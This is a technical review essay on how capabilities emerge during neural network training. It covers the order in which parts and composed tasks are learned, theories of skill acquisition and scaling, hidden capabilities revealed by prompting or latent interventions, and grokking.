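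Models can score near zero on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, because the test is itself a composed task. A model has to know something about the subject and reply in the required multiple-choice format. The models near zero had not relearned the format, so whatever knowledge they still had earned them no points. The upper group had relearned it, and those above the 25 per cent expected from guessing had also recovered some knowledge.

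Other recent work reports abrupt changes without an all-or-nothing score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, that jumped at the same time during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews research on how models work internally. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions during training in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour come from changes in a model's internal mechanism.

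## The order in which parts and wholes are learned

A model should learn the parts of a task before it learns a task that needs all of them. Okawa and colleagues' small image models followed this order with circles and triangles. Language models, however, learn from text that nobody has arranged from easy to hard, so they could learn skills in a different order. Liu and colleagues examined the order of learning in models that other groups had trained on ordinary text and code. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that a model learns a composed task no earlier than its parts, and that different models learn tasks in a similar order. They also expect tasks with similar representations inside a network to have similar learning curves.

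### Ninety-one tasks and ten models

The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, changing upper case to lower case, forming plurals, translating single words, naming a country's capital, doing short sums and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Some come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests. The 38 composed tasks chain two or three operations on a word. For example, one translates a word into English and then reverses it, so "hola" becomes "olleh". Each prompt shows worked examples, and the model has to infer the operation from them.

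The models come from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), Amber and Crystal (7 billion each), and Pythia (several sizes between 410 million and 12 billion). Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from about 300 billion tokens for Pythia. Twenty checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are 50 billion tokens apart, although the researchers give the spacing as roughly 20 billion. At either spacing, the method cannot show which of two tasks a model learned first if it learned both between neighbouring checkpoints.

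In the main analysis, a task counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80 per cent. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged early in all the models. Changing case followed, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of difficult and composed tasks.

The researchers ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model, then compared pairs of models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the largest OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia. Amber and Crystal reached 0.87, even though Amber learned mostly from natural language and Crystal's training data leaned towards code. Shared training data therefore does not fully explain the shared order.

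The study's text describes nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but its correlation table includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Leaving out that model's nine pairs changes the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

### When the whole comes before a part

The evidence that parts come before wholes is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that the composed task emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. They do not explain how they arrived at 76 cases, which is twice the number of composed tasks. Counting every composed task in every model would give a total several times larger.

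Some of the 54 cases may be weak evidence about how models combine skills. "No earlier" includes ties, which are common when checkpoints are far apart. It may also include tasks that a model never learned. Twelve of the composed tasks end with reversing a word, and most models scored about zero on such tasks throughout. When comparing models, the researchers grouped all unlearned tasks together at the end of the ranking. If they did the same here, a task that never emerged counts as having emerged after its parts.

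Using the same pass mark for parts and wholes also favours this order, because a model that has just reached it on each part will usually still fall short on the whole. Some wholes also require more than the listed parts. The simple test of capitalisation uses single letters, such as "b" to "B", but the composed test requires a word, "RUNNING". A model can pass the simple test without being able to capitalise a word, so the gap between learning the parts and learning the whole looks longer than it would if the simple test also used words.

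The 22 inversions are harder to explain by multiplication, because under the product rule a whole can't be more accurate than its weakest part. They must come from differences between how a part is tested and how it is used in the whole, from noise, or from ways of answering that skip a part. All three cases in which the whole came before both parts involve finding a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the input is a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and the correct answer is "t". In the composed versions, the input is a single word, such as "afghanistan", and the correct answer is "A". A model may easily find the first letter of a word but fail to infer from the examples that it should give the first letter of a sentence. In the cat example, "t" is also the first letter of "tree", so the example alone doesn't show whether the rule is to give the first letter of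 the sentence or of its last word.

Shortcuts could explain other inversions. One composed task asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. For "hello" the answer is "h", from "hola", but "hello" also begins with "h". Suppose a model can translate 60 per cent of the test words, and half of the test words share a first letter with their translation. If the model gives the first letter of the English word whenever it can't translate, it will get about 80 per cent of the composed items right but only 60 per cent of the translations. A translation with the wrong ending also fails the translation test but still gives the right first letter.

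Noise can also reverse the measured order, because a single lucky checkpoint is enough to date a task's emergence. The word-reversal test has only 20 items, and a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent has about an 11 per cent chance of getting at least 17 right at each checkpoint. The composed tests have at least 165 items each, so their scores vary much less. This noise mostly makes tasks with small tests appear to emerge too early, so it is more likely to hide an inversion on word reversal than to create one.

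### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends on how the researchers define the point of emergence. They repeated the comparison with four other definitions, each time using all 36 pairs of the nine models.

| When a task counts as acquired | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
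| Accuracy reaches half the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold while still nearly useless at a task. Such a model may seem to acquire a hard task very early, and its ranking will have little in common with that of a model that really learned it.

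The group of unlearned tasks at the end of the ranking probably contributes as well. For example, two models might be tested on 100 tasks, 30 of which neither ever learns. Even if they learn the other 70 in unrelated orders, their rankings will have an expected correlation of about 0.65, because both rankings put the same 30 tasks last. A relative threshold nearly eliminates this group, since every task with a score above zero has a best score and a point in training when the model approached it. Part of the 0.81 correlation may therefore come from the models failing to learn the same tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order. The size of that part depends on how many tasks were never learned.

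Both definitions are valid. A fixed threshold marks when a model becomes useful at a task, while a relative one marks when the model has made most of the improvement it will make. The shared order is the order in which models become useful at tasks. The results don't establish that models also begin to improve in a shared order, and a model could start improving at a composed task long before it reaches any fixed threshold.

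### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

Liu and colleagues then asked whether they could tell from a model's internal activations when it learns a composed task. They ran prompts for a task through the model and recorded the activations at the last position before the answer. They averaged these over the prompts the model answered correctly to get a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. For most models, they computed the vector from the full output of one layer.

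To predict the learning curve of one composed task, the researchers left it out and combined the curves of the other tasks:

predicted accuracy at checkpoint t = w₁ × a₁(t) + w₂ × a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t) is the accuracy on the first known task at that checkpoint, and w₁ is its weight. The weights depend only on how close the function vectors are to one another and are the same at every checkpoint. If the vector for "translate from French and capitalise" is near the one for "translate from Spanish and capitalise", the Spanish curve can have a large weight in the prediction.

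The predictions had an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. In OLMo-2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating from French and capitalising, but only 0.51 for translating into French and capitalising. R² here is the square of the ordinary correlation, so it measures how closely the predicted and actual curves match in shape, not in height. If the true accuracies at three checkpoints are 20, 40 and 80 per cent and the predictions are 10, 20 and 40, R² is 1. Any two curves that rise over training will correlate to some extent, so a fairly high R² is weaker evidence for the predictions than it seems.

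The mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual accuracy, does measure height. Averaged over the nine models, it was about 0.105, or roughly 10 percentage points. When the researchers used only the curves of simple tasks, it rose to about 0.24. R² fell much less, from an average of 0.75 to 0.69, and in two models it increased. The simple tasks therefore help predict the shape of a composed task's curve but predict its height poorly. The accurate predictions depend on other composed tasks, many of which differ from the predicted one only in the language or the kind of word. A developer could use the method to skip testing one composed task, but would still have to test similar ones.

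Liu and colleagues interpret the larger error as a composition bottleneck, meaning that composed tasks share something their parts lack, which could be the skill of joining operations. But the product rule could also explain the error, because a sum of curves with fixed weights cannot in general reproduce their product. If two parts both improve from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, their product goes from 0.09 to 0.36 to 0.81, and no fixed multiple of the original curve gives those values. Other composed tasks already have this late, steep shape, so including them would improve the predictions even if joining operations required no separate skill.

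The researchers predicted 26 of the 38 composed tasks, after discarding those whose curves were almost flat. In practice, the discarded tasks were compositions with reversal that stayed near zero. This exclusion was statistically reasonable because the correlation means little for a flat curve, but it limits the claim to tasks on which accuracy changed. The published scores don't measure whether a model will ever learn a task, which a developer halfway through training would want to know. The method also needs correctly answered prompts to make the vector, so it can't be applied to a checkpoint that fails every item. It demonstrates a connection between how a model represents tasks and how it learned them, but it doesn't forecast that learning in advance.

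### Skills learned in order of use

Why different models should share an order is a question for theory. One candidate is frequency. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, beginning with those that help most often in predicting text. Each quantum is either learned or not. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th most used skill helps on a share of the text proportional to

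1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant. If the training time needed for a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the k-th skill takes k^(α + 1) times as long as the most common one. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill takes about 25 times as long and the hundredth about 630 times.

The theory also explains how a model's average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. Each skill contributes so little to the average that its jump isn't visible. When a model has learned the n most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, ten times as much training lets the model learn about five times as many skills and roughly halves this loss.

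Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label that selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask uses its own three bit positions, and the network must predict whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Some subtasks occur much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

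For language models the evidence is more tentative. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, as the theory predicts if a single skill decides the answer. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these predictions draw on many skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process with no discrete units may be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, the changes to the parameters that would improve each prediction. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. They estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

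This theory treats skills as independent, and its basic derivation assumes that each prediction uses at most one of them, so it has no separate account of composition. If a task required several quanta together, a model would be able to do it once it had learned the rarest one, so it would again learn the whole no earlier than the parts. But if the network learned the whole as a separate unit, only that unit's frequency would matter. A whole that occurs more often than one of its parts could then be learned before that part. Capital letters at the start of names are very common in English text, while questions about the first letter of a sentence are rare. This difference would fit the first-letter inversions, but testing the explanation would require counts of both in the training data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy in which some quanta depend on others might be more realistic.

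### A solvable model of separate skills

The quantization model assumes that a network learns each skill abruptly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives this abruptness from a simplified network trained on the same kind of parity task. In this model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start near zero, they grow slowly at first, then speed each other up until the skill is complete.

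Let r be the strength of a skill, from near 0 to 1, r₀ its value at the start, f the share of training examples that use the skill, and c a constant that includes the learning rate. After training time T,

r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−c × f × T))

If r₀ is 0.0001, the strength reaches 10 per cent when c × f × T is about 7.0, and 90 per cent when it is about 11.4. The strength therefore stays below 10 per cent for more than half of the time it takes to reach 90 per cent. Multiplying sub-skills can't be the cause of this delay, because the model has only one skill to learn. A flat stretch followed by a climb on a real task is therefore not enough to show that the task is composed.

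Since f appears only in the product f × T, a skill half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed. Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a two-layer network learning a single parity skill, then used it to predict when a network with five skills would learn each one. With α = 0.6, the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times. The predictions agreed well with the actual times, although the network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill. In a small transformer, the time at which each of five skills appeared also followed the predicted power of the skill's rank.

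The prediction works because the skills do not interact. Every input activates exactly one parity rule, so in the simplified model, learning one rule neither helps nor hinders learning another. Even on parity, the real two-layer network learned less of a skill than the model predicted when that skill had very few examples. Nam and colleagues speculate that the network treats rare examples as noise. A more important limitation is that no input requires two skills at once, so the theory predicts the precise order in which the parts are learned but makes no prediction about the whole. Nam and colleagues state that it cannot capture complex interactions among skills.

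The sharp boundary between learning one skill and the next may also be a simplification. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, two skills could improve together for a long time, and which one counts as learned first would depend on the threshold the experimenter chooses.

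### How much more scale a combination needs

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) directly addresses combinations of skills, but it covers how they depend on model size and data, not when they appear during one training run. It takes as given the scaling laws, the measured relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader can't know what a writer will say next. The rest, called excess loss, falls by roughly half when a model has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.

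Arora and Goyal then assume that each piece of text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn independently at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood the piece, and they assume that errors on these questions closely track the excess loss. This determines the number of errors, but not which pieces they fall on. Using random graph theory, they show that the errors can't be concentrated on too many skills, however they are spread across the pieces. This guarantees that at least a certain share of skills has an error rate below a certain limit.

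Suppose a model makes errors on 10 per cent of pieces, and a version with ten times the parameters and data makes errors on 5 per cent. If the pieces are joined in twos, the larger model makes errors on at most 10 per cent of the joined pieces, the same rate as the smaller model on single pieces. Each joined piece requires twice as many skills, which can be treated as a random set of pairs, so the original guarantee for single skills holds for pairs in the larger model. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third extends it to sets of eight. These are lower limits on how fast a model improves, so actual models may combine skills sooner.

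| Parameters and data, relative to the first model | Combinations with the same guaranteed competence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Single skills |
| 10 | Pairs |
| 100 | Sets of four |
| 1,000 | Sets of eight |

Arora and Goyal describe competence on combinations of skills as emerging at nearly the same rate as competence on single skills. Researchers plot model size on logarithmic scales, where a factor of ten is one step. That step is large in practice, because training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes roughly a hundred times as much computation.

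The theory predicts that models can handle skill combinations that are absent from their training data. In Arora and Goyal's example, a language has 10,000 skills, and a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, it has seen 10 trillion tokens, but there are about 10³² ways to choose eight skills in order, so it can have seen only a tiny fraction of them. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of counting to design Skill-Mix.

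The short delay for pairs follows partly from how Arora and Goyal define competence. They measure competence on even a single skill by a model's success on text that also requires several other skills, and a failure caused by one of the others still counts against that skill. Liu and colleagues test capitalisation by itself, so a model can show competence on their parts earlier than it could under Arora and Goyal's definition. The two results are compatible, but they concern different delays.

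Because skills are drawn at random, the theory also doesn't include dependencies between them. In the theory, all pairs of equally common skills are equally easy to combine, and frequent skills combine sooner than rare ones. It has no equivalent of a bridge entity, which a model must find before it can begin the second hop of a question. Arora and Goyal derive the improvement from scaling laws, which they take from experiments, and do not model how a network learns to combine skills.

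### Shared structure before specific tasks

Another theory is that a task improves late because it depends on something the model must learn first. Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained transformers to perform several tasks on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar and rules about which words can go together. Performance on the tasks suddenly began to improve once the networks had learned the grammar and these rules. The networks learn this general structure first because all the tasks use it, and a task can lag even if its examples are frequent.

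The researchers compare learning to percolation, in which a connected path suddenly appears as random links accumulate. In a diagram with verbs on one side and adverbs on the other, a line joins each pair that the learner has seen. If "jump" and "run" both occur with "quickly", and "run" also occurs with "twice", a path connects "jump" with "twice". A learner that follows such paths could infer the new combination, the kind of inference that Lake and Baroni's networks failed to make in SCAN. When there are few lines, the diagram consists of small clusters, and most unseen pairs have no path between them. Past a critical number of lines, a single large cluster forms and grows quickly.

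If lines are drawn at random between n items on one side and m on the other, the critical number of lines is about the square root of n × m. With 1,000 verbs and 100 adverbs, that is about 316 of the 100,000 possible pairings, or 0.3 per cent. Four times as many adverbs would double the critical number to about 632. The comparison therefore gives a testable prediction of how the point of sudden improvement shifts as the language gets larger, and Lubana and colleagues used it to account for the shifts in their experiments. But it models only small transformers trained on an invented language. Words in ordinary text do not pair up at random, and nobody has a complete list of the pairings that make sense.

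The order in which skills emerge isn't enough to tell whether frequency or dependency explains it. Plurals may precede capitalised plurals because a model needs the first to learn the second, or merely because plurals are more common. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the training data. If capitalised plurals depend on plurals, adding more examples of capitalised plurals should help little until the model has learned plurals. If only frequency matters, the added examples should help at once. Liu and colleagues describe a method from Mayee Chen and colleagues (2023) that also defines dependency experimentally, so that one skill supports another if training on the first reduces the amount of data needed to learn the second. Chen and colleagues applied the method to further training of existing models and defined their skills by clusters of data, whereas Liu and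 colleagues observed finished training runs and could not change the training data.

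## Skills present inside a model before ordinary prompts show them

Learning curves record how a model responds to ordinary prompts, which may not bring out everything it can do, so a skill can appear on the curve after the model has learned it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it in a particular situation. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of their languages. A listener who never gives them a reason to switch won't learn that they know the other.

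Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that a successful prompt proves a model has a capability, but a failed one doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because a different prompt might work. Elicitation is the researchers' term for the effort to bring out an ability. A model that has learned the parts of a composed task may therefore be able to do the whole for some time before it responds correctly to the usual request.

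### An image generator with one combination missing

Park and colleagues looked for such a period in a small diffusion model, similar to the one in Okawa and colleagues' earlier experiment with shapes. Each image is 32 pixels square and shows one circle, which is red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained the model on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. The prompt uses numbers rather than words to give the circle's size and the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. A classifier judged the colour and size of the generated circles.

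The researchers trained the model five times from different random starting points, and at checkpoints along the way they requested small blue circles in three ways. The ordinary prompt used the value for blue from the training data, which was a dull shade such as 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue. Overprompting exaggerated the colour, up to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The latent intervention changed the network's internal activations instead of the prompt. A small module in the network converts the prompt into a vector h, and the rest of the network draws the image from it. The researchers replaced h with

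h′ = h + α × h_blue − β × h_large

where h_blue and h_large are the components of the vector that represent blue and large, and α and β set the strength of the change.

With ordinary prompts, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others did not. Overprompting and the latent intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues conclude that the model became able to combine "small" with "blue" at about step 6,000, and learned to do so in response to ordinary prompts only later, if at all.

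### Concept signal and the sudden turn

How quickly the model learned an attribute depended on how much that attribute changed the image. Park and colleagues call this the concept signal and define it as

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

where z is the list of attribute values, G is the process that turns them into an image, and zᵢ is one attribute, such as colour. A large σᵢ means that a small change in the attribute alters the pixels a lot, so the model can reduce its training error considerably by learning it. The researchers strengthened the colour signal by using more vivid reds and blues, and the size signal by making the large and small circles differ more. In both cases, the model learned the attribute in fewer steps.

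The concept signal also determined which mistakes the model made early on. A request for a small blue circle at first produced something close to a small red one when size had the stronger signal, and something close to a large blue one when colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, because the outputs resemble a training class that shares the attribute with the stronger signal.

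They plotted the model's outputs during training on a graph with colour on one axis and size on the other. Early in training, the outputs for the missing combination move towards one of the training classes. Then they turn sharply towards small blue. The turn comes at about the step when overprompting and the latent intervention begin to work, but it isn't visible in the ordinary loss and accuracy curves. The researchers reproduced these paths with a simple equation in which the model's target shifts from the training class to the correct combination along an S-shaped curve. The equation doesn't explain why the turn happens, because they built the shift into it.

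Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, explain the early copying with a simpler task. A network has to reproduce points it receives as input. The training points lie in clusters, one along the axis of each concept, and the test point combines all the concepts. In a one-layer linear network that starts at zero, the share of a concept that the network reproduces after time t is

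1 − e^(−a × t), where a = s.d.² + μ² / s

Here μ is the distance of the concept's cluster from the origin, which represents the concept's signal, s.d. is the spread of the examples along that axis, and s is the number of concepts. For two concepts with distances 1 and 2 and almost no spread, a is about 0.5 for the weaker concept and 2 for the stronger. At t = 1, the network reproduces 39 per cent of the weaker concept and 86 per cent of the stronger, so its output is close to the stronger concept's training cluster.

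In deeper networks, Yang and colleagues found that the output can move towards the correct combination, swing back towards a training cluster, and then turn towards the correct combination again, so the test error falls, rises and falls again. They confirmed this pattern in a diffusion model. Their simplified networks have no separate module for reading prompts, so the theory can't explain why an intervention would work before an ordinary prompt does.

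### Faces and incomplete prompts

The gap between the methods can last much longer than 2,000 steps. Park and colleagues also trained the generator on the CelebA portraits and withheld pictures of women with hats. Accuracy with the latent intervention began to rise at about 500,000 steps, but after 2 million steps, ordinary requests for a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without hats. When they withheld smiling women instead, the outputs similarly turned away from a training class, but ordinary prompts had not fully succeeded by 2 million steps.

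Incomplete prompts in the training data can widen the gap. In another experiment, the researchers trained the generator on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the colour in half of the prompts for red triangles. Overprompting produced the missing blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. When the researchers hid the colour in every red-triangle prompt, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones, because it had learned to associate the label for a triangle with the colour red. Captions on real images often leave out the colour too, since few people write "red strawberry". Park and colleagues show a modern image generator producing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

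### Whether the intervention supplies the ability

The main objection to these results is that an intervention may give the model an ability it didn't have. The researchers knew the right answer, pushed the network towards it, and tried several strengths, with four values each of α and β. For overprompting, they tried five colours and reported the highest accuracy. One of the five was the ordinary colour, so overprompting had little chance of scoring worse than the ordinary prompt. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a safeguard against this kind of selection, in which researchers use one set of questions to choose which internal features to change and another set to test the effect.

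Selection alone is unlikely to explain the result. Choosing one of 16 settings adds only four bits, far too little to specify how to draw a circle. The ordinary prompt already specifies small and blue, so the intervention only strengthens that request.

Park and colleagues also found that no method produced small blue circles before the turn. If a push towards blue were enough to create the ability, it should have worked at earlier checkpoints too. Overprompting and the latent intervention began to work at about the same step, although one changes the prompt and the other changes internal activations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers derived h_blue by passing the exaggerated blue through the model's prompt-reading module, so both methods send a stronger blue signal to the same drawing network.

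In a third test, the researchers took the prompt-reading module from the end of training and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some of the five runs, ordinary prompts then worked at about the same step as the other two methods, but in other runs they did not. Where they did, the drawing part of the network must have been ready before the original module could use it. However, the transplanted module had trained for thousands more steps, so this does not show that the earlier model had the complete ability.

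The ability may also have been only partly developed, and the exaggerated prompt may have amplified it. Suppose that, for small circles, the model makes only a fraction of the colour change that the prompt requests. Suppose also that the classifier counts a circle as blue once its colour is more than halfway from red to blue. The most exaggerated prompt requests a change 2.75 times as large as the ordinary one, so it would start to work when the model makes about 18 per cent of the requested change, while the ordinary prompt would need 50 per cent. Overprompting would then succeed earlier even if the ability improved gradually, with no sudden change at step 6,000.

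The best evidence against this explanation comes from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies a prompt's effect by an adjustable factor. Park and colleagues argue that if the ability had developed gradually, strong guidance should have made the sharp turn disappear. The turn remained at every strength they tried, and guidance helped only after it. A more direct test would plot when overprompting starts to work at each level of exaggeration. If that point came steadily earlier as the exaggeration increased, the ability probably developed gradually.

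Park and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some form of prompting, including changes to its internal activations, can get it to produce the right output. By that definition, the model had the capability at step 6,000. Someone who needs the model to respond to ordinary requests would say it still lacked an essential part, the link between the prompt and the drawing network.

### Grokking and hidden progress

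Researchers have also found hidden progress in grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early but becomes accurate on new examples only much later. Two studies looked for changes inside small networks during that delay.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a single parity task, like the subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. The network has to discover which few bits determine the odd-or-even answer. If there are three such bits, a network that has found only two does no better than guessing, because the third can reverse the answer. Accuracy typically stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose quickly.

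One explanation is that the network searches at random until it finds the right bits. But in a random search some runs get lucky early, and in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes. To show what happens instead, they analysed a simplified network that divides the bits into groups, with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for every group, and multiplies the sums. On average, training changes only the weights on the relevant bits, and each of these grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the weight on a relevant bit is

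w = 1 / (1 − t)

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. If each group has 100 bits, the accuracy is approximately:

| Share of training time | Weight on each relevant bit | Weight on each other bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 1 | 94% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has barely changed because the other 99 bits in each group still outweigh the relevant one. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually while accuracy stayed flat. When they limited the number of training examples, the networks grokked, memorising the examples first and generalising later.

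The simplified network also shows how an intervention can supply an ability. A researcher who knows the relevant bits could set all the other weights to zero before training starts, and the untrained network would answer every question correctly. All the knowledge would come from the researcher. This is why it matters that Park and colleagues' interventions failed before the turn.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 epochs to reach high accuracy on the test pairs.

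By examining the finished network, they worked out how it adds. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations for a and b, and compares the result with every possible answer c. The score for an answer is a weighted sum of five waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves reach their maximum at the correct answer and largely cancel out at the others.

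Nanda and colleagues then examined earlier checkpoints using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only these five frequencies are left in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when the five are removed. A rise in excluded loss means the network is relying more on these frequencies and less on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Inside the network | On the test pairs |
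|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The adding mechanism forms, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall | Loss stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers | Loss falls suddenly |

The adding mechanism therefore formed well before the network became accurate on new pairs. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, favoured this mechanism because adding needed smaller weights than memorising. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the loss fell on training and test pairs at the same time.

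Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the finished network and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual way to build such measures, so they are better for explaining a past jump than for warning of a new one. Nanda and colleagues say their measures can't predict when the jump will come.

Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking studies, which usually test new examples of the same kind as the training data. Their own test used a combination that training had left out. They also report a sudden change inside the network, whereas Barak and Nanda found gradual progress. But the studies measured different things. Park and colleagues mainly measured how often interventions produced the right image, and that success rate can jump while the mechanism behind it develops smoothly. In the parity example,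 accuracy rises from 53 to 94 per cent as the relevant weights grow from 5 to 20. Park and colleagues did not track a continuous measure of the mechanism inside their generator, so it may have built up gradually before step 6,000.

### Hidden changes in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct. To repeat Park and colleagues' test, researchers would need an intervention too small to teach the task, and closely spaced checkpoints from before and after the intervention begins to work. Each of the studies below meets only part of these requirements. The image results are therefore a good reason not to treat a failed prompt as proof that a language model lacks a skill, but they don't show how long such a skill might stay hidden. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that predicting which capabilities better prompts or fine-tuning could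 bring out is an unsolved problem.

*Amuro and Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, before and after fine-tuning. Given four worked examples in the prompt, the checkpoints without fine-tuning did not improve over the course of pre-training on three sets of tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, summarising news articles, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. However, the paper reports that additional pre-training improved the model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning.

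Fine-tuning is a much larger intervention than Park and colleagues' because it can change every parameter, and Sun and Dredze used 6,000 examples for each single-task dataset, so it can teach the task itself. But since every checkpoint received the same examples, an advantage for later checkpoints must come from their additional pre-training. That advantage could be a hidden ability to do the task or only a better starting point for learning it. Fine-tuning partly taught the models how to format a response. Matching the test prompt's format to the fine-tuning examples was important for early checkpoints, while later checkpoints could also follow a plain instruction.

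Researchers can also look for a skill's components inside a language model, as *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does for copying. When a sequence of tokens repeats, a model can predict the next token by finding the earlier occurrence of the current one and copying what came after it. An attention head, a component that lets the network draw on earlier tokens, can do this with help from another head that records which token came before each one. In public checkpoints of Pythia models, the helper head's score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, after 1.07 billion tokens of training, while the copying head's score was still 0.019. At the next checkpoint, the copying head's score was 0.93 and the model could copy.

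This is a clear case of a part developing before the whole, but it isn't a hidden ability of the kind Park and colleagues describe, because the copying head and the copying behaviour appeared at the same checkpoint. Any delay between them was too short to see. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that sudden improvements in Pythia models coincide with learning the attention patterns a task needs. Across ten random starting points for each of five model sizes, the timing depended partly on chance. Both studies give evidence of abrupt internal changes in language models, but neither shows that a complete skill was present long before ordinary prompts revealed it.

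Finished models can also contain information that is hard to see in their answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations recorded before Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began to answer. The probes identified which external capabilities a request called for, getting all three labels right in 94 per cent of 920 cases. This shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it. The probes also learned from labelled examples, so a version of the objection to Park and colleagues' interventions applies to them too.

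The loss curve can also fail to show changes in a model. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying. In 347 + 285, for example, the tens digit includes a 1 carried from the units. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 training steps, and the researchers looked for skills the model was still learning after that.

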